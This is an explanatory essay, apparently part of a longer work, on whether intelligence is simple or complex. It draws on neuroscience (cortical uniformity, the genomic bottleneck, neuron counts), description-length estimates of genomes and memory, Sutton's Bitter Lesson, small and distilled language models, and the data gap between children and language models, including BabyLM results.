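In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area handles vision and another handles hearing because they receive different signals. The neocortex looks fairly uniform under a microscope, with about six layers of cells in most places.

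Byrnes defended a version of this idea in 2025. He thinks the cortex is the main source of human intelligence. In his view, it is roughly one learning algorithm that starts from random connections and is repeated in about 100 million small units. He points out that humans invented farming, science and rockets without evolving separately for any of them. He calls the algorithm a simple core of intelligence and thinks language models don't have it. He expects that someone will find it, and that a program based on it could learn to think at a human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

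The range of human inventions shows that the brain is general, but a general system can have many mechanisms. A carpenter can make almost any piece of furniture with a saw, a plane, a drill and a few other tools, none of them designed for one type of furniture. Brains could likewise combine a few dozen specialised operations in new ways.

An obvious objection to the idea of a simple core is that nobody has found one, despite decades of neuroscience. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, take people a long time to find. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, as an example of a hard problem that might turn out to have an elegant proof, but the proof found in 2026 is far from elegant. He argued that language models get almost all their power from imitating people, and that it was unclear how to take them much beyond existing human knowledge. The mathematical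 results of 2026 did go beyond existing human knowledge.

*The atoms of neural computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) makes the best-known case against uniformity. It notes that after nearly four decades researchers still could not agree whether a standard cortical circuit exists. A companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, tentatively lists ten kinds of computation that different circuits might perform, including recognising patterns quickly, holding information in working memory, putting events in order, and variable binding (attaching a value to a placeholder). To understand "the dog chased the cat", for example, the brain has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of chased.

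Marcus and colleagues also give anatomical evidence. The main excitatory cells in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, where they receive signals, as those in the main visual area. The mix of inhibitory cells and the local wiring also differ between areas. Marcus and colleagues doubt that the rewired ferrets prove much, because those experiments swapped one sensory area for another, and sensory areas may share a method for recognising patterns. The team knew of no published experiment that had successfully sent visual signals to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex.

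Strokes in newborns provide some evidence beyond the senses. Language normally depends mostly on the left side of the brain, but children who have a stroke there around the time of birth usually develop good language on the right. This is hard to explain if only one patch of tissue has the right circuits for grammar. It doesn't prove that any patch could support language, since the right side has matching areas in the mirror-image positions.

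Differences between cortical areas are also compatible with a shared algorithm if they work like settings. Engineers can give the layers of a network different sizes without changing how they learn. A 23-fold difference in connections may be a setting of this kind or a sign of a different computation, and counting spines can't show which. The list of ten computations is weaker evidence than it was in 2014, because language models keep track of order, send information where it is needed and connect words to their roles using two kinds of processing repeated in every block. One repeated design can therefore do all three jobs, though the brain may still use several mechanisms.

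### Many instincts around a general learner

Neuroscientists can now sort millions of individual brain cells by which genes are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results for the mouse. Before this work, one specialist had estimated that the cortex might contain up to 1,000 types of cell. The surveys found thousands of types of neuron across the brain, but the greatest variety is in deep regions such as the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which controls hunger, thirst and sleep. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons but comparatively few types. Different parts of the cortex mostly have the same types of cell, with modest local variations.

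Chen and Macosko explain this by dividing the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system grows by copying. The human cortex has become twice as large as the chimpanzee's in the six million years or so since the two lineages split, mainly because early brain cells divided more. The steering system grows by adding new types of cell, because it has to handle many separate jobs. Swallowing, for instance, requires a circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing.

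Byrnes arrived at much the same division, so his position is more complicated than the phrase "simple core" suggests. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, he estimates that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch. Most of the rest consists of drives and reflexes that evolution specified separately. These set the goals and rewards for learning, and he thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such signals.

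Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 case against uniformity, is sympathetic to this division in his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* and gives evidence for elaborate teaching signals. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning, respond when a note comes closer to the remembered one. This corrective signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre.

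The cell counts are consistent with this view but don't establish it, because cells of the same type can be wired differently and the surveys are of mice. The learning system also spans several structures, including the cortex, cerebellum, hippocampus and striatum. Chen and Macosko describe it as running a small number of learning algorithms, which is a more cautious claim than saying it runs one.

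Instincts count towards the complexity of intelligence if they affect how people think or learn. The swallowing reflex doesn't, but a child who attends to faces and voices, enjoys play and wants to copy other people will learn different things from one who doesn't. Language models have none of these instincts. Their developers decide what they learn from and what training rewards, and these decisions do some of what instincts do in humans.

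### People and other primates

Comparisons with other primates show what evolution added to make people. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated the number of neurons in brains by dissolving the tissue into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size. About 16 billion of them are in the cortex, compared with an estimated 6 to 9 billion in other great apes.

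Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, use this continuity to develop Cantlon's proposal that greater processing power explains the human advantage. Processing power here means a general capacity to store information and pass it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. Researchers have proposed many special human adaptations, including grammar, reasoning about other minds and understanding relations, but Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that each explains only one domain.

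They point to simple tasks whose subject matter gives people no special advantage. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and must pick the odd one out to get food. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96.

A larger capacity can also produce abilities that look new. A learner who can hold only three items in mind can never notice that ABAB repeats AB. Checking whether brackets match is a more formal example. The number of open brackets can grow with the input, so a machine with fixed memory cannot check every sequence, however long it runs, but one that gains a little memory as the input grows can.

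Cantlon and Piantadosi see such a limit in a study that gave a child and a bonobo similar experience with language from the age of three months. Over nine months of tests, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo could tell putting water in the Coke from putting Coke in the water, but it had trouble with longer requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", in which the listener has to keep two things in mind.

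Some comparisons between species fit this theory less well. After a year of practice at remembering numbers that flashed on a screen, chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numbers, though worse with six. Neuron counts are also an imperfect measure of capacity. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which may explain why elephants aren't more intelligent than people, but pilot whales seem to have about twice as many cortical neurons as people. In this theory, capacity means how much information the whole system can pass around, which is hard to measure directly. Without an independent measure, researchers risk inferring a species' capacity from the same test results that the capacity is supposed to explain.

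Even if the theory is correct, it limits only the mechanisms that humans added. A primate brain could have grown for six million years without gaining new mechanisms, but it may already have had many. A scaled-up chimpanzee brain, for example, would contain all the specialised parts of an ordinary one.

### People with similar brains

Any account of intelligence that relies on brain size has trouble explaining differences between people. Some people make discoveries in mathematics and others struggle with basic arithmetic, but one healthy adult's brain is rarely twice the size of another's. Brain size correlates with intelligence test scores at around 0.2 to 0.4 in most studies, so it accounts for only about 4% to 16% of the variation in scores. Cantlon and Piantadosi state that their theory is not about differences within a species.

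The scaling laws for language models make the puzzle look harder. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a model with 20% more parameters has a loss only about 1.4% lower. If brains followed a similar law, a 20% larger brain would give hardly any advantage.

A small difference in accuracy can make a large difference in what someone can do. If two people work through a 50-step argument, and one gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 97%, the first will finish without a mistake about 60% of the time and the second about 22%. Their brains could use the same method and differ only in how reliably it runs. For example, many small genetic differences might add noise to the signals between neurons. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why people with higher test scores also tend to react slightly faster.

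Differences in intelligence between people may also look larger than they are, because test designers choose tasks that some people can do and others can't. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, follow a conversation and find the way home, so testing these abilities would be useless for comparing people. The differences between people might be small compared with the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

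People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single general method that works better in some brains than in others would produce this pattern, but so would many separate parts. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores would rise and fall together if each test drew on a different but overlapping selection from a large number of independent abilities. Some people have one extraordinary skill, such as calculating dates or drawing from memory, alongside serious difficulties with everyday tasks, but years of intense practice at one thing could produce this gap even in a brain with a single way of learning.

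## Description length: how much information it takes to specify a mind

A description of a mind can cover either the learner (a newborn's brain, or an untrained network and its training program) or the result of learning (an adult's brain or a trained network). The learner may take much less information to describe because it doesn't yet contain what it will learn, so anyone who calls the description of a mind short has to say which stage they mean.

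### What fits in a genome

The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole sequence holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two copies, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information. The information available to specify a mind is smaller still, because long stretches of DNA repeat one another and the same genome also has to specify the liver, the skin and the immune system.

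The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the genome's capacity with the length of a list of the brain's connections. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. Identifying one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without the strength of each connection. That is about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, so by the same method its list needs fewer than 60,000 bits, which its genome can easily hold.

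Zador concludes that in animals with large brains, the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. He calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck", because the genome must encode everything that evolution passes on about how to build a brain.

Rules don't have to specify every connection, since experience and chance determine many of them. Identical twins have the same genome but different connections, and both brains work. A complete list of one brain's connections would therefore include a huge number of accidental details, so 460 terabytes overstates the information needed to specify a working brain.

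Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so the bottleneck does not imply that babies are born with little more than a simple learning method. A colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, though they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador also notes that genomes can grow much larger than ours, as the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long. He suspects that the tight limit is useful because it favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

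For a program, 775 megabytes is also a lot of space. At 40 characters a line, it would hold 19 million lines of code, easily enough for Minsky's large collection of methods. The genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, but it could still specify a very complicated brain.

### Compressing a network into a smaller one

A rule can generate a grid without generating a skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could produce a network that performs a task before any training of its own.

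Researchers gave every unit in a large network a label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two units and calculates the weight, or strength, of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network. To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

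| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Performance with no further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct, against 98% for a fully trained network |
| Reading handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour pictures into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Close to the fully trained score |

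Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both the digits and the pictures. When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had captured where the weights belonged as well as their typical sizes. The method could also extend to much larger networks, because the labels that identify units lengthen slowly as the number of units grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish about a thousand units, and 37 are enough to label every neuron in a human brain.

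The compression also changed what the networks learned. In a simulation of a running animal, ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, which earned as much reward as running. Networks rebuilt from a 4.9-fold smaller "genome" ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

However, a compressed start did not generally make a network learn faster. On the colour pictures, the network began at a higher level but then improved along the same curve as one that started from random weights. Reusing the picture network's first layer to read house numbers was a partial exception. The network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the training data with the compressed version of that layer, and after 4.8 with a direct copy. The experiments are better evidence that short rules can encode skills than that they can encode the ability to learn,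 and that ability matters more for human intelligence.

The compression ratio is also hard to interpret. Engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss, so a high ratio partly reflects how much larger the original was than it needed to be. The ratio for the brain would be about 600,000, and the brain performs far harder tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues do not present their method as a realistic model of development, and they point out that the method passes on what the large network has learned, which Darwinian evolution cannot do.

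### The cell and the search

A genome cannot build an organism on its own. A fertilised egg already contains membranes, proteins and the molecular machinery that reads DNA, and the embryo develops in a womb. The length of any description depends on what reads it. If a computer already stored the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a one-letter command could print it, but the command would not be a full description of the encyclopaedia.

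Some of what the cell contributes takes little information to specify. The genetic code, which matches 64 three-letter words of DNA to 20 amino acids or a stop signal, takes fewer than 300 bits to write down. The genome specifies the cell's proteins, and much the same machinery works in mice and mushrooms, so that machinery probably holds little information about human minds in particular. Physical processes also fold proteins and move molecules around, and a programmer growing a brain on a computer would have to simulate them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* describes the "uncanny ability" of development to unpack a genome into circuits suited to particular tasks. The objection shows that 775 megabytes is not a complete recipe, but probably not that the missing part is large. Nobody has measured the missing part.

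A second objection is that a short program may be extremely hard to find, like the key to a good cipher. The number of possible sequences of 3.1 billion letters has nearly two billion digits. Evolution tried only a tiny fraction of them, always starting from genomes that already worked, and Zador credits its success to the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. The genome's length therefore limits how much information evolution stored, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much work evolution took to find that information.

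### Short programs and large networks

For a machine, researchers can measure the learner directly. Karpathy's *microgpt* describes a 200-line program that trains a network on a list of 32,000 names. In about a minute on a laptop, the network's loss falls from 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.4. It then produces plausible names that are mostly not on the list, such as "karia" and "alerin".

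At eight bits each, the 4,192 weights take up about four kilobytes, roughly as much as the program. In larger models, the weights take up far more space than the code. Assuming 40 characters a line, Karpathy's nanochat is about 320 kilobytes of code, and GPT-3's 175 gigabytes of weights are about 550,000 times as large. Karpathy writes that full-scale models also use trillions of tokens of text, a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, thousands of chips running for months, and further training to turn a predictor of documents into an assistant. In his view, none of this alters the core algorithm.

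An objection like the one about cells applies here, because the 200 lines need a Python interpreter, which is itself hundreds of thousands of lines long. But the same interpreter runs payrolls and weather reports, and it contains nothing about names or English. A language model's knowledge comes almost entirely from its training text.

A model's weights hold a very condensed version of its training text. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per training token, or one bit for every 14 tokens. Karpathy calls what the model retains a "hazy recollection". Text in the model's current input gets far more space, about 320 kilobytes per token by Patel's estimate, which helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better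 when the chapter is in its input.

The machine's learner is therefore much shorter than the human genome, by a factor of more than 2,000 if nanochat is the comparison. But the genome also specifies a body, a newborn's reflexes and drives, and a learner that doesn't need trillions of words.

### How much a person learns

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated human memory from what people can remember rather than from counts of synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words and short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory counted. He compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material to estimate how much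 was remembered, then divided by study time to get a rate.

Landauer found that people stored information in long-term memory at close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour waking days, that is about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes. His overall estimate was on the order of a billion bits, the same figure Turing guessed a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates from the number of synapses run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, at least 10,000 times higher than Landauer's.

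Part of the gap comes from what the tests measure. Recognising a photograph among 14,000 others takes about 14 bits, but describing everything a person can recall about it could take far more. Landauer also did not measure physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, or working memory. When a critic questioned the method, he replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The title fairly describes the figure, which leaves out the mechanisms that use the memories.

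Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a similar estimate for a speaker's knowledge of English. They counted the bits needed to go from no knowledge to an adult's knowledge at each level of the language.

| What the speaker learns | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distinct sounds of the language | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
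| The sequence of sounds in each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| The meaning of each word | 554,000 | 12 million | 40 million |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,000 | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

For meanings, they treated each of 40,000 words and idioms as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, and estimated from a dictionary database that each dimension contributes about one bit per word. For grammar, they counted the ways to group the words of a sentence. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so identifying the right grouping takes one bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, so it takes about 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the main structures of English, was 697 bits.

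Linguists have argued for decades about how much grammar is inborn, but on this estimate grammar takes only 697 bits, less than the meanings of three words. Mollica and Piantadosi think that any inborn knowledge specific to language is more likely to help with word meanings than with grammar. But the calculation assumes a learner who already expects words to form groups within groups, and the 697 bits don't include the information needed to specify that learner.

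The 1.5-megabyte figure also leaves out intonation, speakers' accents, which words tend to follow which, and how to use language appropriately in conversation. Three hundred bits of meaning may be enough to tell an accordion from other objects, but not to explain how one works. GPT-3 stores facts about the world as well as knowledge of English, so dividing its 175 gigabytes by 1.5 megabytes does not show that the network is 100,000 times larger than it needs to be.

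Another estimate concerns behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks including typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people perform them at roughly 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit because English is so predictable.

According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on devices that connect brains to computers, the rate measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts, but pressing the same key harder, blinking or twitching a muscle does not. The rate therefore depends on how an observer defines the task. On a piano, how hard the player presses a key would count too, because it changes the music. The rate also leaves out the processing behind each choice, such as recognising the keyboard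 and keeping the body upright.

At 10 bits a second, a lifetime of waking behaviour comes to almost two gigabytes, but this figure does not measure a person's description length. A long output can come from a short source, as when a short program prints digits of π for ever. A description of a mind would also have to include what the person would have done in other circumstances, which even a complete record of their behaviour would not show.

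### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known argument for short learners is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power have proved the most effective by a large margin. Sutton attributes this mainly to the falling cost of computing. He argues that researchers with fixed computing power can improve a program only by building in human knowledge, but that far more computing becomes available over a little longer than a typical project. Researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but the approaches compete for their time, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to use more computing.

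He gives four examples:

- In chess, deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. They objected that this was not how people play.
- In Go, the same thing happened 20 years later, when search combined with learning from self-play overtook programs designed around human knowledge.
- In speech recognition, a competition in the 1970s set systems with knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract against statistical ones that did much more computation. The statistical systems won, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
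- In computer vision, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges or cylinders. Modern networks have dropped these ideas and perform much better.

Sutton sees the same pattern in all of them. Building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but then progress stalls, and a breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning. He calls the lesson bitter because the method that succeeds is not the one people preferred.

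He concludes that search and learning are the methods that seem able to keep improving with any amount of computing, and that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world whose complexity is endless. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

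People who cite Sutton's essay as evidence that intelligence is simple are therefore using only half of its argument. Sutton expects the learner to have a short description and what it learns to have a very long one. The history he recounts supports the first expectation better than the second. The failure of hand-made theories of vision shows that researchers had not found a simple account, but one might still exist. When a network learned clock arithmetic, its method could be described in a few lines of trigonometry.

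Sutton also concedes that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image. Zador takes the opposite lesson from convolution, which was partly inspired by the visual cortex. He thinks there may be many more such constraints for engineers to discover. The two positions are compatible if a search process finds the constraints, as evolution did for animals.

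Karpathy objected to Sutton's hope for a single algorithm that learns everything from scratch, because evolution gives animals a head start. A zebra, for example, runs after its mother minutes after birth. Patel replied that evolution supplies the algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows, which supports Patel, but the zebra, like Zador's mice, shows that evolution can also pass on particular skills.

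### A small core of reasoning

If most of what a model learns is facts, the part that reasons might be small. Karpathy thinks that training on text gives a network two separate things, knowledge and the internal procedures that let it solve problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the rest, which he calls the "cognitive core". He guesses that a core of about a billion parameters could one day hold a productive conversation, looking up facts when it needed them.

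Karpathy's main reason is the poor quality of the training text. He says a typical internet document is nothing like a newspaper article and much of the text is rubbish, so models have to be large to absorb it, and most of that effort goes into memorising. He also thinks memorising gets in the way of finding general patterns, which people have to look for because their memory is poor. Patel asked why the core should need as many as a billion parameters, pointing out that within a couple of years a model with 20 billion had overtaken the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion. Karpathy answered that a model probably needs "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", and some basic knowledge so that it does not have to look everything up.

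Small models have improved. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, compares GPT-3, which got about 44% on the MMLU exam, with a version of Google's Gemma that has about 3 billion parameters and gets about 65%. In 2022, Chinchilla scored 67.5% with 70 billion parameters. At eight bits a weight, Gemma lowers the upper bound on the information needed to reach GPT-3's score from 175 gigabytes to about 3. But MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so this shows that small networks can hold more of both, not that reasoning can be separated from knowledge.

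Many small models also learn from larger ones, a process called distillation. Goedecke explains why it works so well using a training text that contains the sentence "one plus one is five". Ordinary training penalises a network as heavily for predicting "5" as for predicting "sausage". A large model's probabilities would show that "5" is nearly as good as "five", so each example teaches the small model more. A small model's size therefore doesn't reflect everything needed to produce it. Like a short genome, it may depend on a much larger search.

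Goedecke doubts that reasoning will separate cleanly from knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and apply it more generally only after practice, so removing the examples from a network might remove the technique too. He also cites research at Anthropic suggesting that larger models form broader concepts. A question about dogs may activate only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while in a large one it may also activate patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such concepts, it may need many parameters.

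Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. He imagines a version of himself that is equally clever but knows far less, and concludes that it "would effectively be kind of dumb". He also doubts that knowledge gets in a model's way. Looking things up is only a partial substitute, because someone has to know enough to realise what to look up. Karpathy concedes some of this by allowing for basic knowledge, but they still disagree about how much knowledge a good reasoner needs.

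For narrow tasks, a network can be far smaller than Karpathy's billion parameters. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. Its two layers repeatedly process a puzzle and a draft answer to improve the draft. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, which was more than most large language models at the time, but only about 8% on a harder successor.

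The network reuses the same weights on each pass, which gives it a great deal of depth for very few weights. Its success shows that about seven megabytes of weights can be enough for some difficult puzzles. But the researcher trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the training data for the grids included the worked examples from the test puzzles. The network cannot read a question in English or apply what it has learned to planning a journey, so it is much less than a general core.

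Modern language models have also remained large, and in February 2026 Karpathy still put them at hundreds of billions of parameters. One explanation, from Goedecke, is that large models improve alongside small ones and users keep choosing the better model. When he wrote, small models were already stronger than GPT-3.5, but people mostly used them as toys or as parts of larger systems. The number of parameters needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, so the size of the first network to reach a level is a poor guide to how much information that level needs.

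## Data: how much experience a learner needs

People become fluent after hearing far fewer words than language models process in training. Of the six measures, data gives the best reason to think that human intelligence contains something complicated that the machines lack. People may make up the difference by starting with inborn knowledge, learning more from each example, or having experience that a word count leaves out.

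### Words heard and words processed

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds on how many words a person takes in. A child surrounded by talk hears up to about a million words a month, and a child in quieter surroundings hears about a tenth as many. A keen reader adds perhaps ten million a year. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists how much text two 2024 model families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, were trained on.

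| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| 20-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | 9 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 18 trillion |

Qwen2.5 processed 300,000 times as many tokens as even a talkative family says around a child by the age of five. Compared with the well-read 20-year-old, the ratio is 45,000. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, which hardly matters at this scale.)

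Part of the gap comes from comparing different accomplishments. Qwen2.5 has learned programming, law and many languages, which no five-year-old has done. Frank adds that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help but often test models on complex reasoning. He doubts that fairer tests would close the gap, though, because adults pass most of the same tests after encountering far less language than the models. A child who has heard relatively little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

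### Sight, touch and company

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. If the eyes send the brain about a megabyte a second, which is in line with common estimates, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day would receive about 80 terabytes of visual data by the age of five. Eighteen trillion tokens, at about four characters each, come to about 70 terabytes, so the two amounts are roughly equal in raw bits.

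The essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, finds this unconvincing because most of the stream is predictable. Someone sitting in a room sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next. He notes that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens are usually enough to represent an image. He adds that people who are deaf or blind often have normal reasoning ability, which would be hard to explain if intelligence depended on the volume of sensation.

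The senses may still matter for the quality of the data. A child who hears "cup" while holding one gets a direct clue to the meaning. Researchers have tried to give machines a little of this sensory information in BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a person hears while growing up. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 contest, a model trained on text, pictures and captions averaged 55.8 across the language tests, compared with 55.4 for a model with the GPT-2 design trained on text alone. Pictures with captions therefore did little for language, but they are a poor substitute for handling objects while a parent talks about them. The contest's ready-made image data may also have held the models back.

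Social interaction could also help by letting children create their own chances to learn. Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes a framework by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and her colleagues. Technology Networks reports that, in this framework, children create these chances by pointing, crawling and making sounds. Gwern doubts that children are good at choosing what to learn from. He notes that they watch the same video hundreds of times, and that he once spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a video game because he liked the sound.

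BabyLM has also tested a simple form of interaction. In one track, a larger model may give feedback on the small model's writing. The 2025 winner used the larger model to score the small one's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. Models trained on ordinary text still generally did better.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to learn it from experience alone, so people must be born with some knowledge of it. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

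1. The sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars.
2. Children hear what people say, but they get little reliable information about which sentences are wrong.
3. Children nevertheless settle within a few years on the same complicated grammar as the people around them.
4. So children must favour some grammars over others before they hear any language.
5. The preference is specific to language. Chomsky called it Universal Grammar.

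English questions illustrate the problem. From "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?", a child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives the correct "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Chomsky held that children follow the correct rule although they rarely hear sentences from which they could learn it.

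Step 4 is hardly controversial, because any learner that goes beyond its examples has an inductive bias, meaning it favours some generalisations over others before it has data. Step 5 is disputed. A general preference for groups within groups might lead children to the right rule, and the same preference could serve just as well for planning a meal. Separately, the genome's 775 megabytes leave room for people to inherit a good deal of information.

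In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) says that these models "essentially lay this issue to rest" because they master almost all the main features of grammar without the built-in constraints that generative linguists (those who follow Chomsky's approach) considered necessary. When he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, it correctly moved the second "is" to the front. Some versions of the argument for built-in constraints claimed that learning without them was impossible, so he thinks one working example is enough to refute those versions.

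Chomsky once said that a child cannot learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Piantadosi replies that a single sentence can shift millions of parameters at once. Many different settings also work equally well, so a learner does not have to find one exact combination.

Piantadosi's case is weakest on data, and he partly concedes this, writing that it will be important to see how well the models do on human-sized datasets. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data, and that this is the main mystery of language learning. A model trained on trillions of words shows that a learner without built-in grammar needs at most that much data, which is far more than a child hears. This refutes the claim that such a learner can't learn a language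 at all, but not the claim that it can't do so from the data a child gets.

Some generative linguists accept part of the criticism. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but deserved, and thinks the evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument gives the attack some support.

### Training on a child's share of words

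BabyLM tests the open question directly. Since 2023, its organisers have asked researchers to train the best language model they can on either 10 million or 100 million words. The standard collection contains 29 million words of transcribed conversation with children, as well as children's stories, film subtitles, telephone calls and simple encyclopaedia articles. Since 2025, the rules have also limited training to about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

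The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ on one point, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people score close to 90%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the results across several years. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the new multilingual track was 80.75% in September 2026. Some small models do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the data gap for basic grammar is much narrower than the totals suggest.

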